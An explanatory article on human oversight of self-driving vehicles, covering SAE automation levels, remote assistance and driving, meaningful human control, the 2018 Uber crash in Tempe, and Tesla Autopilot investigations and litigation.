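# Human oversight of self-driving vehicles: law, ethics review and the limits of real-time review

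## Who drives, who watches, and when a person can review a decision

A self-driving vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle in which computers steer, brake and accelerate using data from cameras, radar and other sensors. "Human oversight" includes watching from behind the wheel, responding from an office to the vehicle's requests for help, deciding beforehand which roads it may use, and investigating crashes. How much a person can achieve in any of these jobs depends on which part of the driving the machine performs and how many seconds the person has to step in.

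### The driving task and the levels of automation

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in 2014. It defines the *dynamic driving task* as the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, recognising what is on it and responding, planning manoeuvres such as a lane change, and signalling to others with lights and horn. The task does not include choosing the destination. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform this whole task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking is not an ADS because it acts only momentarily and does not change the driver's role.

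Nearly every ADS is limited to an *operational design domain*, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle designed to drive only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A domain's limits can be blurry in practice. A motorway system that needs visible lane lines may continue through a short stretch of worn lines by following a digital map or the vehicle ahead, and call on a person only when the lines stay missing.

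The standard grades systems from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (no limits on where the system can drive). Most disputes about oversight concern the three intermediate levels at which the person's job changes most.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drives | System steers, brakes and accelerates; driver does the rest | System, within its domain | System, within its domain |
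| What the person must do | Supervise at every moment | Resume driving on request | Nothing |
| Who brings the vehicle to a stop if the trip cannot go on | Driver | Usually the person | System |

The person at Level 3 is the *fallback user*. SAE International does not expect this person to watch the road, only to be receptive to an alert, as someone can notice a fire alarm without monitoring it. After the alert, a Level 3 system should be able to keep driving for at least several seconds. At Level 4, the system must reach a *minimal risk condition* without help. This is a stable, stopped state, which may be on the hard shoulder or in the lane where the fault occurred. Stopping is meant to be less risky than continuing to drive, but it is not necessarily safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes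 an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions, this response was unsafe.

A level describes the role that the designers gave the person, not what the person actually did. Under the standard, a driver who ignores the road while a cruise-control feature is running is still the driver. Companies often staff test vehicles with a *safety driver*, a trained employee who watches the system and takes over when it errs. Even if the company is developing a Level 4 vehicle, the employee's job resembles that of a Level 2 driver, because a system under test may fail without any alert.

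### People at a distance

When nobody sits at the controls, a person elsewhere can help over a wireless link. SAE International distinguishes two kinds of help. In *remote assistance*, the person gives information or advice and the vehicle keeps driving itself. For example, a Level 4 vehicle might stop because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In *remote driving*, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

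Many researchers add a third form, remote monitoring. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, describe a remote monitor as someone who watches the vehicle's behaviour in real time and cannot take over any part of the driving task. In June 2026, Shi, Wolf and colleagues from German universities, research institutes and industry proposed dropping this category in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*. They recognise only assistance and driving, and treat monitoring as a part of each. They argue that nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for and what to do about it, both of which depend on the task the monitoring serves.

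They also draw a new line between remote assistance and remote driving. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path, and then acts on the steering and brakes. A remote person is assisting if the vehicle uses their input only for sensing or planning, and driving if the input goes straight to the controls. The equipment they use does not matter. An operator who turns a steering wheel to show that the vehicle should go around an object is still assisting if the software treats the movement as a hint and works out its own path.

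How closely a person must watch depends on the task. A remote driver must monitor continuously, while a remote assistant may look away as long as the vehicle stays within its operational design domain. The assistant must keep watching, however, after directing the vehicle somewhere it would not have gone by itself. An assistant who declares an area clear may cause the system to ignore an object it had correctly detected, and the system's collision avoidance can no longer be relied on there.

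This scheme assigns responsibility better than one based on job titles, because it settles who performs the driving task at any given moment. But an inspector visiting the control room cannot tell an assistant from a driver by looking, and would need to know how the vehicle's software handles the input.

### In, on and outside the loop

A second set of terms describes how much a decision depends on a person. Someone is *in the loop* when the vehicle needs that person's approval to carry out the decision, as with the remote assistant and the bag. Someone is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene, as a Level 2 driver or a safety driver does. A passenger in a Level 4 taxi is *outside the loop*. A person's position can change during a trip. For example, a Level 3 user is outside the loop while reading and becomes the driver after answering a request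 to take over.

A vehicle that needs a person's approval waits if that person is slow to respond, and may block a lane in the meantime. When the person is only watching, the vehicle carries on with its planned action, so a slow reaction has the same effect as consent.

### Three times for review

People can examine a vehicle's decisions before deployment, during driving or after an incident. Before deployment, engineers and authorities can spend months deciding whether a vehicle may run after dark, and they can ask for tests and change their minds. During a drive, while the vehicle is stopped, a person can use a camera picture to determine whether the object in the lane is a bag. After an emergency stop, a person can examine why the vehicle stopped and whether it needed to. German law assigns this task to a *technical supervisor*, whom it requires for driverless vehicles.

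Some decisions happen too fast for a person to review them as they are made. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car covers that distance in just over a second. People can decide beforehand how the system should respond to pedestrians and study afterwards what it did, but they can take part at the time only if there is enough time to act.

### The time budget of real-time review

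For a person at a distance, the time needed is a sum of six parts:

**total time = detecting the problem + sending the data + understanding the scene + deciding + sending the answer + acting**

Shi and colleagues describe the steps that add up to the total delay. The vehicle compresses its sensor data and sends them to the control room, which decodes and displays them. The operator perceives the scene, chooses a response and enters it. Software encodes that input, the network carries it back, and the vehicle translates it into a form its systems can use. *Latency*, the delay on the link, occurs once in each direction, so a one-way figure covers only part of the wait.

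During all of this the vehicle keeps moving:

**distance = speed × time**

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres each second. If each of the six parts takes half a second, a round number chosen only for illustration, the total is three seconds, and the car travels almost 42 metres before its brakes begin to slow it. Putting the person in the driver's seat removes the two transmission delays but still leaves two seconds, or about 28 metres, so a perfect network would solve only part of the problem. Doubling the speed doubles both distances, and an oncoming car at the same speed doubles the rate at which the gap closes.

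A person can review a decision during a trip if the vehicle stops first or the system asks for help early enough. Hans and Walter write that remote assistance works only when the vehicle is at a standstill, so a moving vehicle that meets a problem must stop before it can get help. They count this as a weakness because the stop interrupts the trip and may hold up traffic. Remote driving also allows a person to take over while the vehicle is moving, provided that the system asks well before the difficult stretch. Their preference for remote driving deserves some caution, since Hans works for Vay, a company that provides it, but the point about timing holds regardless.

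The network can also fail altogether. Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection. In their example, a remote operator is guiding a vehicle through a construction site that its automated driving system cannot handle when the connection degrades. The operator can no longer control the vehicle, and the automated system is outside the conditions it was built for. They propose permitting remote operation only where the vehicle can still reach a minimal risk condition without the operator, using a dedicated system if necessary.

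Detection, the first term of the sum, is the hardest to bound. A system can raise an alert when it recognises that it is in difficulty, but when it has misread the scene it raises none, and the person must notice the error unprompted.

### Meaningful human control

People may still be answerable for driving decisions even if they cannot review most of them as they happen. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account of how. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate on autonomous weapons, where states and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control over lethal force but had no detailed theory of what it meant.

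Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that a person's presence is enough for control. Someone in the loop can press a button whenever a light comes on, without the information or the options to do anything better. Someone else may have real power over the machine but misjudge what it can do. Their account draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their actions when the process behind an action responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of that process and arrive at two necessary conditions.

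The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond reliably to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the facts that bear on them, including in circumstances that differ from the current ones. An example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A driving system that recognised pedestrians by the crossing under their feet would have the same defect, even if it performed well at marked crossings.

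The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. In a military example of how this can fail, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. Neither group meets both parts of the condition, so responsibility does not properly rest with either. A car's engineers and its owner could be in the same position.

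Neither condition requires a hand on the wheel. A drunk driver who is incapable at the moment of the crash is still responsible, because responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Control can likewise lie in earlier choices by designers, legislators or road authorities. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a vehicle unable to deal safely with cyclists might remain under meaningful control if it had its own lane. Having a hand on the wheel does not satisfy the tracing condition if the driver cannot realistically do what the design requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore want psychological evidence on what drivers are able and motivated to do when a system needs them to act.

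### The difficulty of measuring it

One objection is that nobody can check such conditions. The account does not specify whose reasons count or how much responsiveness is enough, so people who agree on the definition may still disagree about a particular car. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) concede in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that methods for testing meaningful human control remain underdeveloped. They note that earlier evaluations relied on crash analyses or on interview questions written for another purpose.

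Several researchers have tried to make meaningful human control testable. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, draws on work that sorts a driver's reasons by scale, from obeying the law and getting home down to overtaking and steering. If a driver wants a smooth lane change, the test is whether the car's lane change feels smooth to them. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2021) propose four properties that designers can look for: explicit limits on the conditions in which use is morally acceptable, compatible representations of the situation in the human and the machine, enough human ability and authority to control the outcome, and a link from each action to a person who is aware of being responsible.

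George and colleagues turned three of the four properties into questions for 24 drivers in a simulator at Delft. Each driver steered a car that travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. In eight trials the automation failed without warning and headed for a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent a collision. In half of these trials the driver and the automation steered together through forces on the wheel. In the other half the automation steered alone until the driver applied enough force to take over. After each trial the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they had felt in control, understood and responsible, and the researchers compared these ratings with the steering data.

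Drivers who shared the steering reacted sooner, by about 1.3 standard deviations. Some of that gap may come from the measurement, since the researchers detected the start of a response differently in the two modes. When driver and automation pushed against each other more, drivers gave lower ratings for how well the car had understood them, as the researchers had predicted. Slower reactions went with higher ratings for sufficient control, although the researchers had expected them to go with a weaker sense of control.

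George and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They tested 24 people aged 23 to 36, all connected to one university. Still, their result is a reason not to rely on questionnaires alone. A driver's feeling of being in control is fairly easy to record, but in this experiment it was a poor guide to how quickly the driver would act.

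## Uber in Tempe, 2018: a paid monitor in the driver's seat

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving vehicle. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed by Uber, sat behind the wheel.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates the causes of transport accidents and does not assign legal blame. The report combines data from the car, video of the driver and records from her phone.

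### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system (ADS). It was on the second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The road was dry and had street lights, and the speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). Herzberg was crossing well away from the nearest crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | System's classification and predicted path | Car and safety driver |
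|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Nothing detected | Driver looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, stationary | |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, stationary | |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | Car leaves a curve |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, stationary | |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | |
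| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, in the car's path | System suppresses braking |
| About 1 | | | Driver looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Driver starts to steer left |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was still about 107 metres away, but the software failed to predict her path. Whenever it changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's past positions, so each switch between "vehicle" and "unknown object" made it treat Herzberg as a new object. It then predicted her path from what objects of that class usually do, assuming that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and an unknown object would stay where it was. It could predict that someone would walk across the road away from a crosswalk only if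 it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber expected pedestrians to cross in such places. Its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Its training course rehearsed the situation with motorised dummies, but Uber had not prepared its software to handle it.

When the system finally predicted a collision, with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed braking under a rule that Uber called *action suppression*. The rule applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or a more abrupt onset of braking than Uber allowed. The delay lasted one second, or until the safety driver took over, while the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for hazards that did not exist.

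After that second, the system would brake up to its limit only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe. The system did not alert the driver when the suppression began, so Vasquez got the first warning 0.2 seconds before impact.

### How the design came to rest on one person

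The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could respond to pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not rank conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems running, in 20 versions that varied how Herzberg walked. The warning came 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 versions, because slowing gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing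 a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber also resolved the technical conflict by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority.

On the night of the crash, the car's factory automatic braking was off and Uber's own emergency braking was restricted, so avoiding a collision depended on Vasquez. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and report unusual events on a tablet.

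An attentive person could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB found that nothing blocked the view of Herzberg from the moment the system detected her, although a driver would not normally have been looking towards her until the car left the curve. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin to respond. The lower figure is cautious because they subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, as if it would have stayed at full speed while braking. At the braking rate the police had determined for the site, 0.92 g, a car travelling at 44 mph stops in about 21 metres. The car was 74 metres from Herzberg when it left the curve, so a driver would have had nearly 2.7 seconds before the brakes had to be fully on.

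Vasquez had about one second to react after she looked up. Earlier in the same trip, the system had sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later. She could respond when alerted, but before the car hit Herzberg, the design required her to notice without a prompt that the system had failed.

### Attention during long, uneventful watching

Researchers call the gradual loss of performance in this kind of work the *vigilance decrement*. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists conditions that produce it, including a long time on the task, too little stimulation and few important events. People in this state become easily distracted or drowsy, and are likely to turn to something unrelated to driving. In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) describe how partly automated driving creates such conditions. On a monotonous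 highway, the driver has very little to do but must be ready in case the car fails to respond to a threat. One hypothesis is that too little work leaves the driver underaroused, and *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* applies it to these vehicles.

Experiments support the general idea, but the size of the effect varies. *Mind the road* measured people's brain activity and reactions to hazards in a driving simulator, once while they drove manually and once under partial automation. Reaction times rose slightly over time under automation and stayed fairly stable in manual driving. The difference between these trends was statistically significant, but neither time nor the type of driving had a significant effect on its own. Earlier simulator studies by Greenlee and colleagues had found a more general decline, especially under automation.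 *Mind the road* suggests that manual driving holds attention better because it gives people more to do.

Better automation can make the problem worse. The NTSB cites research showing that people detect fewer failures in a system that rarely fails, and calls the resulting lack of checking *automation complacency*. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Vasquez had completed it 73 times, and each uneventful trip gave her more reason to expect another.

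While the car was moving on public roads that evening, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, during the first lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time. According to records from a video service, her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

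The vigilance decrement only partly explains the operator's distraction. She began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car entered a public road, so the monotony of that evening's drive cannot have prompted it. Complacency built up over months of laps may have done so, and the NTSB treats her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency. But its evidence about her gaze comes from one trip, so it cannot show whether she had watched more carefully on earlier laps.

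### Who supervised the safety driver

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made note-taking simple enough for the driver to do alone, and removed the second person so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. The change gave the driver an extra task that occasionally took her eyes off the road. It also removed a colleague who might have seen Herzberg or objected to the phone.

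Uber had a clear rule against drivers using phones, and it could detect violations because a camera faced the driver in every car. WIRED's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes a poster in the company's garage that showed a driver looking at a phone, along with the words "It Can Wait." But supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

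Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule in these occasional reviews. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The company kept no record of how often it checked, so the rate of violations cannot be calculated. Still, managers had evidence before the crash that a ban and a poster were not keeping all drivers watching the road.

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no background in safety management. The division followed its drug-testing policy only sporadically and never tested Vasquez, even after the crash. Neither drugs nor fatigue on her part played a role, but the NTSB took the lapse in testing as further evidence of an inadequate *safety culture*, the shared values and habits that shape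 how an organisation handles risk.

Arizona treated the presence of a person in a self-driving test car as a reason to require less of the company. Under an order the governor had issued 17 days before the crash, companies testing cars with nobody inside had to state in writing that the vehicles met certain requirements, such as being able to reach a minimal risk condition, though the state had no process for verifying these statements. Companies testing with a person inside had to follow only the ordinary traffic rules, so Uber submitted nothing. The state did not ask how a company chose that person, kept them alert or checked their work, even though the safety of other road users, who had not agreed to take part in a test, depended on these things.

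The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing inattentive drivers, and that experts review each application before testing began. At the end of 2019 the state still had no such requirement, and other companies could test there as Uber had.

### Charges against one person

The prosecutor for Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because his office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, agreed to decide only whether to bring charges. In her letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) reported "a very thorough review of all the evidence presented" and found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (quoted by the law firm Jones Day, 2019). Her office gave no further reasons. Fortune (2019) reported that she wanted the police to investigate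 Vasquez further and that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

In 2020, Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Street safety advocates objected that the case left out Uber and the designers of the car and of a dangerous road (Streetsblog, 2020). Vasquez, the only person charged, pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

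Without knowing Polk's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether she thought Uber's decisions were reasonable or merely doubted that she could prove a crime. Homicide law is also easier to apply to a single inattentive driver than to a series of decisions by engineers and managers that each reduced safety somewhat. The legal outcome is therefore weak evidence about how much each party contributed to the death.

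### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), before prosecutors charged Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human may absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen unintentionally, because news coverage and official categories such as "human error" direct attention to the person at the controls.

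Elish's main examples predate self-driving cars. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps they should have left running. They had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. In 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 lost control after ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving them to fly the aircraft. When one of them made the correct movement, the stall warning came back on. She finds that in both cases early news coverage focused more on people's mistakes than on the design that had made those mistakes likely.

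Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. In the 1980s, by contrast, the press blamed the computer after a software error caused a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already established the manufacturer's fault. The Tempe crash was highly publicised, and within days the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that police might seek charges against the safety driver.

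Vasquez's conduct is a harder case for the theory than either of Elish's main examples. The plant operators had misleading instruments, and the pilots had contradictory warnings. Vasquez had a clear view, a working brake and at least two seconds, but she was looking away because she had broken a rule she knew. It is fair to blame her for that, because she had real control over whether the car stopped.

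Vasquez did not control how much depended on her. Uber decided to have one person in the car instead of two, switch off the factory braking system, suppress its own system's braking without alerting the operator, and leave most of the recordings unwatched. If the Volvo and Thatcham tests are a fair guide, the factory system alone would probably have saved Herzberg's life even with Vasquez looking at her phone. Yet the criminal case ended with the conviction of the employee who had the least say in those decisions. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone fits how punishment was distributed here, though it does not excuse Vasquez's own part.

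It describes what happened to the technology less well, because any blame Vasquez took did not protect Uber's testing programme. Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test within eight days, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May.

The NTSB attributed the crash to more parties than prosecutors charged, but it named Vasquez's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. In *Death By Uber 4*, human-factors specialist Marc Green calls this ranking inexplicable. He thinks the NTSB rightly showed that repeating the route so often made a loss of vigilance inevitable, yet it still treated that loss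 as the primary cause. He also objects to "complacency" as an explanation because it locates the fault in the person's mind.

Green is right that the ranking is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's own statement that humans are very poor at monitoring automation. But a loss of vigilance does not by itself explain why Vasquez started a television show on a phone. The evidence fits a shared failure better than it fits one party's fault or an inevitable lapse, because Vasquez broke Uber's rules and Uber ran its tests as if the rules were enough to prevent such behavior.

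### What changed in road testing

Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph instead of 45. The lower limit gave people more time to react and cut braking distance by more than two-thirds, since braking distance grows with the square of speed. The company put a second person back in the car and gave the driver no task except watching the road and taking over. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, down from as many as ten, with a break after two. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

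Other changes reduced Uber's reliance on the driver. Uber kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed action suppression and let its own system brake hard even when that could only soften an impact. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with this software, the car identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Uber already knew the details of the crash it was simulating, so the result shows that it had fixed this fault but gives little evidence about other faults.

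Pennsylvania's transport department also changed its approach, publishing guidance in July 2018. Officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. A company seeking a permit had to explain how it would deal with tired or inattentive safety drivers. To test above 25 mph, it needed either a second person in the front of the car or enhanced training for a driver working alone. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state did so, and the department asked each for more information before granting a permit. By late 2019 all six were using two people per car. No comprehensive study had yet examined whether state rules of this kind reduced crashes.

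## Tesla and the Level 3 handover: drivers as overseers

Uber chose its safety drivers, trained them and could dismiss them. A carmaker that sells driving automation gives its customers a similar job, but without a training course, a colleague in the next seat or a supervisor who might check the video. Carmakers have tried two versions of this job. At Level 2, the customer has to watch the road all the time and correct the system unprompted. At Level 3, the customer may look away but must take over when the system signals.

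Level 2 automation depends on drivers watching the road even when they have little to do. This is doubtful because attention declines during long periods of monitoring, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot show what happens when this constant supervision fails. Level 3 lets drivers stop watching, but they must be able to take over in time when the system asks. A UN regulation normally gives them at least ten seconds to do so, and researchers have used simulators to measure how long drivers need.

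### What the Autopilot crashes had in common

Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps the car's distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps it in its lane. Tesla classes Autopilot as a Level 2 system. Its more capable product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is meant to drive from door to door, but the driver remains responsible throughout. Tesla also runs robotaxis, which its employees can drive remotely, but in the cars it sells, the driver is the only overseer.

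The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States and, unlike the NTSB, can seek recalls. It began investigating Autopilot after crashes at scenes where first responders were working. In June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which eventually covered about two million cars.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the document that closed the case in April 2024, covers 956 crashes reported through August 2023. Investigators excluded 489, mostly because data was lacking, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. A companion document, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), shows that 75 of the 489 involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, so the main findings concern Autopilot alone. The remaining 467 crashes fall into three groups.

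| Type of crash | Number | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | Neither the system nor the driver responded properly |
| The car lost grip and left the road | 145 | Autopilot was on in wet or slippery conditions |
| The car drifted off the road after the driver had overridden Autosteer | 111 | The driver apparently did not realise that Autosteer was off |

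All 14 deaths in these crashes occurred in the frontal collisions. For 109 of those collisions, investigators could determine when an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least ten seconds before the crash in 19 cases, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in eight. Rafaela Vasquez would have had two to four seconds in Tempe, so more than half of these drivers had longer than she did. In 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked in the last second or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

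These figures cover only drives that ended in a crash. The agency has no record of drivers who looked up and braked in time, so the figures cannot be used to estimate what share of Autopilot users stop watching. They do show that when supervision failed, it was seldom because the driver had too little time to react.

NHTSA also found that the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged. A car can monitor its driver by sensing touch or force on the steering wheel, or by tracking the head and eyes with a camera. At the time, Autopilot mainly checked for slight force on the wheel, which usually accompanies attention but which a driver can also apply while looking at a phone.

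NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier because it paired weak checks on the driver with a system that took on a lot of the driving. For example, when drivers of the other cars nudged the wheel, lane centring paused and then resumed by itself. Tesla's Autosteer resisted and then switched off, which can teach drivers to leave the wheel alone. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much, while competitors used words such as "assist".

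When Autosteer switched off in this way, the cruise control stayed on, which created another danger. A driver might move the wheel enough to cancel Autosteer, see the car holding its speed, and assume that it was still steering. The agency examined 55 such crashes closely, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. These drivers had intervened, as a Level 2 driver should, but did not know that they had taken over the steering.

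### The recall and the newer investigations

Tesla filed recall 23V838 in December 2023, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla accepted that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse and described a remedy intended to make the warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which feature was on.

On the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened a new query, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. The agency had learned of further crashes in cars that already had the update, and its first tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Tesla had also made part of the remedy optional, and drivers who turned it on could easily turn it off. This is a questionable way to protect inattentive drivers, since those who most need the safeguard may be the most likely to decline it.

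In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, including running red lights. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation* lists it among several active inquiries into Tesla. Red lights are hard to supervise because the driver has to judge whether the car is about to brake. At 50 km/h, gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared has to begin about 32 metres before the line, while hard braking at 8 can wait until 12 metres. A driver who expects the car to brake gently therefore has about 1.4 seconds to notice that it hasn't and brake hard. Drivers can avoid this by braking early every time, but then the feature is of little use to them.

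NHTSA opened a separate investigation into poor visibility in October 2024 and moved it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, reports that the investigation grew from 2.4 million to 3.2 million vehicles in that time, and that the agency must complete the analysis before it can pursue a recall. NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. That is a small number for so many cars, but it includes only crashes the agency learned of through mandatory reports or the media.

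NHTSA wants to know whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving system can detect when its visibility is poor and "alert the driver with sufficient time to respond", as quoted in Strong's *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*. Under SAE International's scheme, a Level 2 driver should be watching anyway and cannot count on a warning. By asking about timely alerts, NHTSA is judging a Level 2 system partly by what drivers need at Level 3.

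### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil case tested how far the driver's duty to supervise protects the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek, the car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The collision killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a case summary for law students, adds that the system had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians.

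Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. While looking for his phone, he had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. In August 2025 a federal jury found him mainly responsible but assigned about a third of the fault to Tesla. The verdict against the company was $243 million, including $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are awarded in addition to compensation to punish the defendant.

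McGee's conduct resembles Vasquez's, since both looked away from the road because of a phone. The legal results differ partly because Arizona prosecutors had to decide whether each party had committed a crime, while the Florida jury could divide fault by percentage. The jury could therefore find both that McGee had failed badly and that Tesla had made the failure more dangerous.

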